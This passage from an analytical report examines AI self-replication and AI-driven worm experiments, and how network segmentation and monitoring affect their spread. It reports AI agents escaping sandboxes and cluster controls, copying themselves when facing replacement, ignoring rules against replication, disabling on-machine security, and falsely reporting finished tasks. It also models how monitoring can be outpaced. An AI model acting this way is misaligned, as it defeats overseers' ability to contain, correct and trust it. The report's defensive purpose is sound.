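Some of the planted weaknesses were documented software flaws that a patch would fix, and others were more general mistakes, such as leaving a default password in place. The worm did about equally well against both, with success rates of 52 and 55 per cent when each machine counts equally. Most of the worms in this history relied on a few specific flaws, plus password guessing in some cases, and could not exploit other mistakes. The Toronto worm's ability to do so is the most direct evidence that reasoning raises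 *v*. It also means that the worm could still enter some machines at a company with perfect patching.

The worm gained full control in 44 per cent of its attempts. In two thirds of the failures, it had identified the weakness and chosen a suitable attack but made a mistake in carrying it out. It still took most of the network because a machine that resisted one copy faced further attempts from others. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single data-centre processor. Guan and colleagues expect mistakes in carrying out attacks to become rarer as models get better at writing code.

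The experiment also included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given the public descriptions, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Two of the flaws help only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. Only the third is relevant to crossing a boundary, because it lets an attacker in over the network. The worm succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts against that flaw.

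The number of infected machines grew at a steady rate at first and then slowed. An ordinary worm's growth accelerates because each new copy also attacks other machines. With only 33 machines in the trial, extra copies may have had too few left to attack, so the trial is a poor guide to how the worm would grow in a network of thousands.

Real networks also have fewer weak machines. Guan and colleagues call the density in their trial "artificial" and say they did not test whether the worm could find weak machines scattered among well-defended ones. For a rough calculation of how much this matters, suppose the worm takes over 70 per cent of the weak machines it can reach, as it did in the trial, and none of the others.

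| Machines with a usable weakness | Machines the worm can take over | Reachable machines at which *R* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the trial | 70% | 1.4 |
| 23%, as in Cheswick's sweep of AT&T | 16% | 6 |
| 5% | 3.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 143 |

In the trial, each copy could reach 32 other machines, so the worm was far above the threshold and only extreme segmentation could have stopped it. If 5 per cent of machines were weak, ordinary microsegmentation could be enough. At the university that Basta and colleagues studied, microsegmentation cut the average machine's reach from 299 others to about 13, which would lower *R* from about 10 to less than 0.5, though the hubs would make the real *R* higher. It is hard to choose the right row for a modern company, because surveys of known software flaws don't cover the set-up mistakes that this worm could also exploit.

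### Protection inside an infected machine

The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls on the machine where it was running. Guan and colleagues concluded that no protection inside a machine the worm controlled could count as a boundary. They ran the worm in virtual machines, enforced containment from the physical servers underneath, which the worm had no access to, and blocked all outgoing traffic by default.

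Some microsegmentation products enforce their rules with software on each machine. A worm with full control of an infected machine could turn off the rules there, including the ones that limit outgoing connections. Its neighbours' rules on incoming connections would still apply, since the worm doesn't control those machines yet. A separate firewall between the machines would keep working in both directions. A company that relies on software in each machine should therefore count only on the receiving machine's rules to block the worm.

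AI agents under test also reached outside systems in 2026. Air and colleagues cite an incident in which Claude Mythos exploited real flaws and escaped its sandbox. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion in July. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous agent system, and a forum post, *adaptive agentic worms are here*, describes the agents' goal as passing a test. An escape is evidence of an agent's skill if the agent broke a boundary by exploiting a flaw in its container, but it is mainly evidence about the testers if they misconfigured the boundary and forgot to close a route out.

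### Taking over a machine and copying to it

Palisade's experiments used a simpler layout than Toronto's. In the main trials, Air and colleagues connected two simulated machines through a private network. One ran the agent and held the weights to be copied. The other ran a web application with one easy flaw and no defensive layers. The researchers named the target in the prompt and told the agent to break in and install a working copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered when they queried it.

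| Model | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% (29 of 36) | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% (0 of 85) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
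| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 0% (0 of 25) | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models were copying the largest Qwen model. Palisade's headline figures leave out runs in which the model refused. This makes sense for measuring ability, but GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and the largest Qwen model in 77 of 124. Most models had fewer than 50 completed runs, so small differences in the table mean little, but the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 over nine months is far too large to be chance.

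Most of the open-weight models were much better at breaking in than at copying themselves. The largest Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of runs but produced a working copy in only 19 per cent. The biggest drop came just after the break-in, when many runs failed to locate the model's files. The older 35-billion-parameter model gained control in 36 per cent of runs and never produced a copy. Its same-sized successor gained control in 81 per cent and produced a copy in 13 per cent.

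The Toronto worm failed much less often at this stage, putting copies on 88 per cent of the machines it took over. Its task was easier because in the main trials it copied only its own program, and the researchers had written software to help with the copying. In a separate test with real graphics processors, the worm also installed its model, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

The gap between takeover and replication helps defenders, because an attacker that takes over a machine without copying itself leaves them one intruder to remove instead of a growing number. It offers the machine's owner little protection, since an intruder with full control can already steal or destroy what is on it. The gap is also closing, with Opus 4.6 producing a working copy in four runs out of five.

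### Four machines on three continents

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In the chain that ran from Canada to India, which used the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, Palisade gave the first agent a single prompt, and no human intervened after that. Each target had a different flaw, and the prompt contained nothing about the later ones. Palisade stopped the experiment after three copies, although the last one was working.

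None of the targets in this chain was behind a network boundary, although the chain covered long distances. Each server accepted web traffic and remote logins from the Internet, and the researchers had set up each machine so that the name in the prompt led to the next target. A server in India that anyone can contact is easier to reach than a computer in the next room behind a firewall. The chain does show that the copies remained capable, which a worm needs to keep spreading.

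In the more controlled version of the test, which used the largest Qwen model, the success rate was 19 per cent for the first copy, 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third. If an agent has one attempt at each stage, the chance of completing all three is

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. A worm that can try again does better. At a success rate of 33 per cent, each copy needs more than three attempts, on average, before defenders remove it to keep *R* above 1. At 81 per cent, it needs only slightly more than one. A boundary that leaves each copy with two suitable targets might stop the weaker model, if the copy can't retry, but not the stronger one.

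Specialists outside Palisade doubted that the results would carry over to real companies. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a much less alarming result in a company with even moderate monitoring. The targets were easy both because they had planted flaws and because nobody was monitoring them. Later tests removed the planted flaws, but none added defenders.

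### Small models on household devices

Anthropic's experiments concerned cheap household devices. In the main test by Zhou and Freeman, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 tried to install a much smaller model on eight emulated Android devices. Saxton reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) that GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, and 华尔街见闻 adds that it reached seven in the other, for a total of 39 out of 40.

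The test let the agent in without a login check, so Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound. A firewall separated the test from other networks, but there seem to have been no barriers between the devices. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026) covered the findings as a threat to ovens, televisions and vacuum cleaners, but the test had made it easy to break into the devices.

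It did test, separately, whether a model can get another model running on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware, ranging from a small circuit board to a powerful desktop computer. Ordinary malware often fails on unfamiliar hardware because a program written for one device may not run on another. An attacker that can reason therefore has an advantage even on a network with no boundaries, since it can spread through a mixture of machines that would stop a program written for one of them. The Morris worm, by contrast, could run on only two families of computer.

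Small models still made mistakes over the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete it, but GLM-5.2 was too large for the devices it was spreading to. The television boxes ran a model slowly, and only after people had set them up. Saxton quotes Zhou and Freeman as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Saxton also put a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that controls his lights, with a list of three devices it could operate. It followed his rules for a while, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One home experiment is weak evidence, but this sort of mistake would interrupt a long sequence of steps.

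The test also began inside the boundary that most homes have. A typical home router rejects connections from the Internet unless a device inside has requested them, so a replicator would first need an exposed device or some other way in. Once inside, it would usually find a flat network. Kimwolf's two million devices show that ordinary malware often gets inside, but the success rate of 39 in 40 applies only to what happens after entry.

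### The AI Security Institute's ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network built to test attack or defence. The UK AI Security Institute uses ranges to measure how far an AI model can get through a company's systems without help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over an entire range. That range was a small network with weak defences.

On 1 December 2026 the Institute reported a much stronger result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. In every run that finished, the two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network whose designers had not planted a way in. Both models did original security research in the process. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. A takeover by GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168.

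Three conditions helped the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and an error in the set-up gave the models more initial access than the Institute had intended. The extra access makes it hardest to judge how well the models cross boundaries, because it may have let them skip a barrier. The size of the advantage is unclear.

We also can't tell from a takeover of the whole network how much its internal boundaries slowed the attackers. If the network was heavily segmented, the models might have broken through several barriers or followed the permitted paths between segments, as Stuxnet did in the Siemens design. Measuring the effect of segmentation would take at least two versions of the same range, one flat and one segmented, with the same starting access. The result does show that strong models no longer need planted flaws. That answers half of O'Reilly's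 criticism of the Palisade tests, but not the half about monitoring.

Taking over a network is also different from replicating across it. GPT-6.2 Astra is a closed model and its weights were not on the range, so it could not have copied them. Any open-weight model it installed instead would have had to continue the spread. The Toronto worm is stronger evidence about spreading than this test, but weaker evidence about breaking in.

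| Test | Layout | Defences | Starting access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto worm | 33 machines on a flat network | None active; a planted weakness on every machine | One machine inside, plus processors outside | On average, 23.1 machines taken over and 20.4 copies |
| Palisade, main trials | Two machines with no firewall between them | None; one easy flaw | The agent's own machine and the name of the target | A working copy in 0 to 81% of runs without refusals |
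| Palisade, chain | Four servers open to the Internet | None; one easy flaw on each target | The first server | Three copies, one after another |
| Anthropic, household devices | Eight emulated devices, sealed off from other networks | No login check | Open access to the devices | Copies of a small model on 39 of 40 devices |
| AI Security Institute, hardest range | Simulated company network | Hardened, with no active defenders | More than intended, because of an error | Takeover in every completed run |

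### Scarce exploits or well-divided networks

Worms that cripple companies around the world have been rare since 2017. Advocates of segmentation might credit better network boundaries, which would be worrying if AI agents can get through them. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues for another explanation, that few people could build such a worm at all.

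An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw. Halstead and Righetti call one "elite" if it can spread without any action by the victim, gives the attacker extensive control over the machine, and works on widely used software. They consider the shortage of elite exploits the main bottleneck for worms that destroy or lock up data.

Their best evidence comes from 2017. In April, the Shadow Brokers published exploits developed by the NSA, and within two months both WannaCry and NotPetya had used them. Company networks can hardly have changed in that time, so the new supply of exploits seems to explain why two such large outbreaks came so close together. The flaw was already public, since Microsoft had released a patch in March, but a reliable way of exploiting it had been scarce.

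The record from before 2005 supports the same conclusion. Individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of machines, and Halstead and Righetti attribute the later decline to better security, which left the major attacks to states. But better security includes boundaries such as the Windows firewall, which Microsoft began to turn on by default in 2004, putting many flaws out of reach of worms on the Internet. An exploit that spreads by itself needs a service that other machines can contact, and every firewall leaves fewer of them. Exploits are therefore scarce partly because of how people arrange their networks.

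The two explanations also apply to different stages of an outbreak. The supply of exploits affects how often a large worm appears. A network's layout affects how much of it the worm can then infect. NotPetya, for example, disrupted TNT worldwide but not FedEx's other companies. GovAI's account fits worms like WannaCry well but does not cover worms that needed no elite exploit. ILOVEYOU relied on people opening an attachment, agent.btz on their USB sticks, and Shai-Hulud on stolen publishing keys.

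Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters, with 17 to 21 people in each round. Most agreed that elite exploits were much harder to develop than the other parts of a worm, in many cases by a factor of ten or more. They had read an earlier version of the report, which makes their agreement weaker support. The ranking also compares only the tasks of a worm's maker, so it doesn't account for the layout of the victim's network.

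Survey respondents considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full time for three months, to develop an elite exploit. The median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and the expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold. Halstead and Righetti warn that these figures are good only to an order of magnitude. As a rough guide, if large worms became three times as frequent, boundaries would have to cut the damage from each by two thirds to keep the total the same. If they became five times as frequent, the cut would have to be 80 per cent.

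The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both estimates predate Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative. They did not think AI had reached the threshold at the time of writing, because no model as capable as Mythos was publicly available without strong safeguards.

That changed within months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos could. Simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also published an assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most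 capable open-weight model for cyber work.

A complete exploit may still fall short of an elite one, because it may work only on an obscure program or need a victim to click on something. Nobody has run the study of hackers that GovAI's threshold describes. Defenders can use the same ability. Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Mythos, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. They had about five months before a comparable open-weight model arrived. Some respondents to GovAI's survey had doubted that a four-month head start would be enough, and the slow patching before WannaCry lends some support to that doubt.

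If exploits do become common, network boundaries will matter more than they have since 2017, because a shortage of exploits will no longer prevent most outbreaks from starting. A company's record of avoiding large worms is weak evidence that its boundaries are good, since few worms have tested them.

### What a reasoning worm gains from each extra path

A worm with a fixed attack can use a permitted path only if the machine at the other end has the flaw it exploits. A reasoning worm can use almost any flaw in that machine. Suppose 30 per cent of the machines at the end of permitted paths have some usable weakness, and one in ten of those has the flaw that the fixed worm needs. The fixed worm then gets through a path 3 per cent of the time. If a reasoning worm succeeds in 44 per cent of its attempts on weak machines, as the Toronto worm did, it gets through about 13 per cent of the time. The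 table assumes one attempt on each path and treats the paths as independent.

| Open paths at each boundary | Fixed worm crosses one boundary | Reasoning worm crosses one boundary | Fixed worm crosses three | Reasoning worm crosses three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 13% | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 14% | 51% | 0.3% | 13% |

With five paths at each boundary, the reasoning worm is almost 50 times as likely as the fixed worm to get through all three boundaries. But if the defender closes four of the five paths, the reasoning worm's chance falls to 0.2 per cent, slightly less than the fixed worm had with all five open. The numbers are invented, apart from the 44 per cent, and a worm that kept trying would do better. The example suggests that reasoning makes spare paths much more dangerous and that closing them can make up for a large gain in the attacker's skill.

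Reasoning may also help a worm choose its path. Guan and colleagues point out that attackers used to have to choose between paying heavily for an expert team to tailor an attack to one target and releasing a worm that could reach many targets cheaply but only with the attack it carried. Stuxnet's makers did the tailored kind of work when they infected contractors who had access to Natanz. An AI-steered worm could, in principle, identify an infected laptop as belonging to a supplier with a connection to someone else's factory and try that connection first. None of the five tests shows whether agents would do this well, since each took place within a single network or against targets the researchers had chosen.

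An agent could also attack the firewalls themselves. If it can do original security research, it might more often find flaws like the one Witty exploited, especially in devices that inspect traffic in detail.

The main disadvantage of reasoning is that it involves trial and error, and failed attempts can give a worm away. If each attempt on a path succeeds with probability *p*, and defenders notice each failed attempt with probability *d* and then shut the worm out, the chance that it gets through first is

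*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

provided that they never notice a successful attempt.

| Success rate per attempt | If defenders notice no failures | If they notice 1 in 10 | If they notice 3 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 34% | 15% |
| 44% | 100% | 89% | 72% |
| 80% | 100% | 98% | 93% |

On a difficult path, even mediocre monitoring stops most attempts to cross. O'Reilly had this situation in mind, but none of the 2026 tests reproduced it. Monitoring that relies on noticing failures becomes less useful against a more capable worm, because the worm fails less often. At a success rate of 80 per cent, tripling the share of failures that defenders notice lowers the worm's chance of crossing only from 98 to 93 per cent. Defenders would also need to recognise successful attempts, which is much harder when the worm arrives over a permitted path with a valid login.

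## What replication evaluations show about network boundaries

To spread between network segments, an AI agent has to attempt it, cross the boundary, take control of a machine on the other side and set up a working copy there, all before anyone stops it. Success rates in evaluations of AI replication range from zero to 100 per cent, largely because the evaluations test different parts of this sequence. Most concentrate on setting up the copy, and few include a boundary.

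### RepliBench

The researchers at the AI Security Institute who built RepliBench (2025) started from the outcome, an AI system that replicates without human control, and worked backwards to the abilities it would need. That gave them the four areas described earlier: obtaining weights, getting them to run on new machines, obtaining resources, and persistence. They wrote 20 families of tasks to cover these, with 86 tasks in all. (The Institute's web page gives 65 in its text and 86 in a caption. The AI Security Institute's abstract for the paper has 86.)

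In one family of tasks, a model signs up for an account with a cloud provider, using simulated email and text messages. In another, it has to pass a know-your-customer check, the kind of identity check that banks use. In a third, it has to set up a copy of an agent on another machine, and the copy then has to do the same.

Each task is scored separately, so no model has to complete the whole sequence. The main results use pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9.

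Ten attempts are a generous allowance for an agent that has to avoid notice. If attempts are independent, a pass@10 of 50 per cent needs a success rate of only

1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7 per cent

per attempt. Suppose an agent with that success rate tries to cross a boundary, and defenders notice one failed attempt in ten and then shut it out. By the formula used earlier for trial and error, it gets through first 42 per cent of the time. If they notice three in ten, the figure is 19 per cent.

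In the evaluations most relevant to network boundaries, a model must send a set of weights to another server, past security measures of varying strength. Models managed this when the security was simple but struggled with more realistic defences. These evaluations test whether a model can get weights out of a network, which matters most to a developer guarding a closed model, rather than whether it can move between a company's office and workshop networks.

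### From 5 to 60 per cent

The Institute's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives success rates on simplified versions of 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so it does not include Claude Opus 4.6 or the other models that did best in Palisade's replication experiments.

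An agent's success rate on a whole task can be much lower than its average success rate on the parts. If it had to complete four stages in a row, with a 60 per cent chance at each, it would finish 13 per cent of the time. Weak stages can lower this further without changing the average. With chances of 90, 90, 30 and 30 per cent, the agent would finish only 7 per cent of the time.

AISI found that models did best at the early stages of replication, obtaining money and computing power, and worst at the later ones, setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. An agent that rents its computers needs the early skills, and a company's internal firewalls do little to stop it. An agent that spreads through a company's existing machines can skip the early stages but depends on the later ones. In 2025, models were therefore closer to replicating on rented computers, which segmentation doesn't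 cover, than to spreading through a company's network.

Models may have since improved at the later stages. Opus 4.6 set up a working copy in 81 per cent of the Palisade runs in which it did not refuse. Palisade used a different task, so its results cannot be added to the Institute's trend line, but they suggest that the 2025 figures are a poor guide to current models.

### Copying with the login supplied

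Two studies from Fudan University tested the complete copying sequence instead of its parts. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave agents built on two open-weight models a one-sentence instruction to replicate. A trial succeeded if a second copy of both the model and the agent program was running separately from the first. Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) succeeded in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion) succeeded in nine.

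In those trials, the copy ran on the same machine as the original, so the score of nine out of ten involved no copying across a network. The team had first seen an agent copy itself between two computers on a local network, but moved to one isolated machine for safety.

The second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested whether 32 models could copy themselves to a separate target. The original and the target were containers, which behave like separate computers but share one physical server. The agent had to log in to the target, but the prompt contained the login details. Eleven models succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded in seven. A model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three.

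The agents still had to work out a lot for themselves, because the researchers left necessary software off the target and gave no instructions for starting the model. An extra, harder test used what the researchers call a "restricted network environment", in which other programs on the target were already using the network ports that the agent needed. The agent had control of the target, so it shut those programs down. It would not have had that option if the obstacle had been a separate firewall.

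The closest substitute for a defender was a time limit of two hours for larger models and 40 minutes for smaller ones. Pan and colleagues compare this to the time before a human supervisor notices an escape. The limit is much shorter than the ten-day median for detecting an intrusion, but suspicious behaviour didn't shorten it further, so an agent could make any number of conspicuous mistakes before time ran out.

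*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five smaller tasks. The easiest was to copy a program file within a folder, and none required copying anything further than a neighbouring container. The models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. The benchmark's replication scale runs from level 0 to level 5, but its tasks stop at level 2, below replication to remote machines (level 3) and spread across a network (level 4).

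SOCK limits each container to about 10 megabytes of network traffic. The weights of Palisade's largest model are more than 11,000 times that size, so the benchmark can only test whether agents can copy programs and instructions. Unusually, it also measures how noticeable an agent is, using a separate container that logs the agent's activity. But this monitor never intervenes, and the final score combines noticeability with speed, success and resource use. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks and scored 7.6 out of 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and scored 52.8, so the final scores rank the two models in the wrong order for their ability to copy themselves.

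Anthropic's household-device test also gave the agent its access. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that the researchers gave the model directing the copying its own server. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the experiment involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He is right that the agent did not have to break in and that the directing model did not copy itself, but Zhou and Freeman had already stated both limits. The test does show that a model can manage the installation. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2 completed the full cycle.

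### Agents that nobody told to replicate

In all of these tests, the agents were asked to make a copy. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would make copies without being asked. The team is from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and is separate from the one that built AgentWorm. It put agents based on 21 models in charge of an online service running on Kubernetes, widely used software that starts, stops and moves programs across a group of machines called a cluster. The agents had permission to manage the cluster.

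In the first test, the agent had to reduce the load on the service when it became overloaded. A normal way to do this was to start more instances of the service, which also created more copies of the agent. The researchers counted the trials in which an agent started more instances than it needed. Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 4 each made copies in all ten of their trials. Qwen made more than it needed every time, while Claude never did.

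In the second test, an automatic process kept removing instances, and the agent had to keep the service available. Adding instances to the same group did not help, because the process removed those too. The solution, which the researchers call an escape, was to set up a new group that the process did not manage. Claude Sonnet 4 escaped in 40 per cent of trials and made too many copies in 90 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had also been restrained in the first test, escaped in 70 per cent.

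Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents show a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. That is a strong reading of the results, because the agents had been told to keep a service running, and Kubernetes exists largely to start extra copies of services. Some of the excess replication looks like poor administration. In one trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet successfully set up a replacement, but misread the original's continued shrinking as a sign that the replacement had failed, and created another.

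An escape in this test also stays inside the cluster. The agent uses permissions it already has to move from one administrative group to another, and it crosses no firewall. The closed models ran on their providers' computers throughout, so the agents copied the agent program but not the weights, a process this report calls copying their instructions.

In a variation of the first test, the researchers added a sentence to the instructions forbidding the agent to use or interfere with cluster resources. The share of trials in which o4-mini made copies fell from 90 to 20 per cent, while the share for Qwen3, with 32 billion parameters, fell only from 100 to 90 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies entirely. The paper's text says that all the Claude models complied, but its table shows Claude Sonnet 4 still making copies in every trial. In AgentWorm, written rules also reduced the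 spread, and an enforced sandbox ended it. A company that wants to limit an agent's copies should set the limit in the cluster's controls, where the agent can't ignore it.

When the researchers also threatened to shut the agent down if it failed, o4-mini's rate rose from 20 to 30 per cent. The paper treats this as a sign that survival pressure overrides restrictions, but the increase amounts to one trial out of ten.

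A follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), assesses newer models, such as GPT-5.2, for other risks, but its replication results cover 21 older ones, such as GPT-4o. The figures match those in the earlier paper except that two rows are swapped. In the earlier paper, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 made too many copies in 70 per cent of trials when it reasoned before acting and in 40 per cent when it did not, while the follow-up reports the reverse. The follow-up is probably right, because the earlier paper gives the model without reasoning a risk score of 0.85, and by its own formula a model that makes too many copies in 40 per cent of trials can't score above 0.70. If so, reasoning reduced how often this model made too many copies.

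### What each evaluation covers

The table puts these tests beside the hacking experiments of 2026.

| Evaluation | Access given or won? | Boundary to cross? | Defenders? | Complete chain? | Propensity tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench | Varies by task | Security around the weights, in one family | None reported | No, parts scored separately | No |
| Fudan, 2024 | Given | None; same machine | None | Yes | No |
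| Fudan, 2025 | Given; login in the prompt | A login check | None; a time limit | Yes | In one side test |
| Agent Matrix and follow-up | Given | None; same cluster | None; an automatic process removes instances | Within the cluster; closed models' weights stay outside | Yes |
| SOCK | Given | None | A monitor that only records | No, programs only | No |
| Anthropic, household devices | Given | None between devices | None | For a smaller model than the one in charge | No |
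| Palisade | Won, through a planted flaw | None | None | Yes, with an open-weight model | No |
| Toronto worm | Won | None; flat network | None | Yes, in a separate test with real processors | No |
| AI Security Institute, hardest range | Won, with extra initial access | Unclear | None active | No copying | No |

The side test in the second Fudan study deserves caution because the agent's instructions came close to asking for replication. The agent found a file announcing that the system would be replaced because of its replication risk, and copied itself to another machine. Nobody had explicitly told it to replicate, but it had been told to maintain the system's "persistent operation" during the upgrade.

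None of the tests in the table included a defender, meaning a person or program that was looking for the agent and could shut it out. The column for boundaries is also nearly empty. Its few entries refer to a login that the researchers supplied, protection around a file, or a network whose internal layout is unclear.

### Reading a high score

A high score on a copying test removes one reason for confidence, that an agent might get into a machine and then fail to install itself. How much this matters depends on the network. The rough formula for the reproduction number needs a term for copying:

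*R* = *n* × *v* × *c*

where *n* and *v* have their earlier meanings and *c* is the share of the machines it breaks into on which the agent manages to set up a working copy. The earlier results put *c* at about 30 per cent for Palisade's largest Qwen model and 88 per cent for the Toronto worm. The table assumes that either could break into one reachable machine in ten.

| Machines each copy can reach | *R* if 30% of takeovers produce a copy | *R* if 88% do | *R* if all do |
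|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 8.8 | 10 |

The outbreak dies out with four reachable machines even if the agent never fails to copy itself, and it grows with a hundred even if most attempts to copy fail. The copying score determines the outcome only in the middle row. A defender who doesn't know which row describes the network can't tell whether a rise in the score is dangerous or makes no difference.

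Most published scores estimate only *c*. The Toronto and Palisade experiments also estimate *v*, for machines with planted weaknesses. None of them estimates *n*, the quantity that segmentation changes, so no score on these tests can show whether segmentation works.

A high propensity score indicates only that an agent with wide permissions may use them to make more copies than its owner wanted. This is a reason to limit each agent's permissions to one segment of a network, because the boundaries between segments don't stop an agent that already has an administrator's account in all of them.

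### Reading a low score

A low score can have several causes besides a lack of ability. When it does reflect a lack of ability, it seems more useful to defenders than a high score, since an agent that can't install a copy on an open machine is very unlikely to install one behind a firewall.

One is the number of trials. In the second Fudan study, 21 models failed all ten times. A model that succeeds 26 per cent of the time would still fail ten times in a row about once in 20 attempts, so ten failures can't rule out rates up to about that level with the usual 95 per cent confidence. In the earlier example of segments with four fresh paths each, the defender needed the chance of crossing to stay below 25 per cent. Even if the test had included such a crossing, ten failures would not have been enough to show that. If each copy can reach 13 others, as at Basta and colleagues' university, the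 threshold is about 8 per cent, and the tester would need 38 failures in a row.

Another is the software around the model, which supplies its tools and organises its planning. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported in 2024 and early 2025 that their models could complete only a few of the tasks that replication involves. Pan and colleagues argue that those tests failed to draw out what the models could do, since weaker models completed the whole sequence with the Fudan team's software. Software did make a difference on a programming test in late 2024, when AISI found that the best outside software raised success rates by almost 40 per cent.

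But the two sets of results don't contradict each other as directly as the Fudan papers imply. According to the Fudan team's own comparison, Google's test included getting a machine from a cloud provider and OpenAI's included a Bitcoin wallet, while the Fudan agents were given login details for a practice server. The Fudan test was easier at the start, but its final step was harder because the agent had to copy its own model rather than install a small standard one.

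Models also sometimes avoid the task. In RepliBench, some reported finishing when they had done nothing, some identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue, and some skipped steps that seemed unethical. Refusals are much more reassuring in closed models, whose developers control how people use them, than in open-weight models, which others can train not to refuse.

Finally, failing a task rules out only the replication routes that depend on it. Models failed RepliBench's identity check completely, which would seriously hinder an agent trying to rent computers through ordinary financial channels. But the Toronto worm steals its computing power, so it never has to prove its identity. Similarly, an agent that copies only its instructions doesn't need to be able to extract weights.

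### The case for testing the parts

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try. AISI's researchers argue that the method can still rule out replication and give warning before it becomes possible.

The first part of the defence is that a model probably can't replicate if it lacks any one of the abilities replication requires. The AI Security Institute offers this as evidence for what it calls inability-based safety cases, in which a developer argues that a model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. The argument doesn't depend on a realistic network, because a model that can't start a copy on an unprotected machine would fail on a well-defended one for the same reason.

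This argument is sound as long as the list of required abilities is right and the tests draw out the model's best performance. The Institute makes the first condition explicit by limiting the claim to "the model we are considering", meaning its own account of how replication would work. Both conditions become harder to meet as models improve, because the argument has fewer failed tasks to rely on. Models passed 60 per cent of the simplified tasks in 2025, and Opus 4.6 copied another model in four runs out of five in 2026, so we can no longer comfortably argue that the strongest models are unable to replicate, though the argument may still hold for small ones.

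The argument that component tests give early warning has a better record. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 scored zero on Palisade's end-to-end test. A model gets a zero on such a test until it can complete every step, so the score doesn't show how close it is to succeeding. Tests of the individual steps can show this. In early 2025, RepliBench found that models could already do many of the steps and warned that the remaining gaps could close quickly. About a year later, Palisade's agents were making working copies.

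Warning about network boundaries, though, can only come from tasks that test them. Among the tasks the Institute has described, only weight extraction comes close, so a model could get much better at moving between segments without any change in the published trend. The cyber ranges are more likely to reveal such an improvement, although the hardest one did not separate the effect of its internal boundaries from other factors.

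### Replication in company safety frameworks

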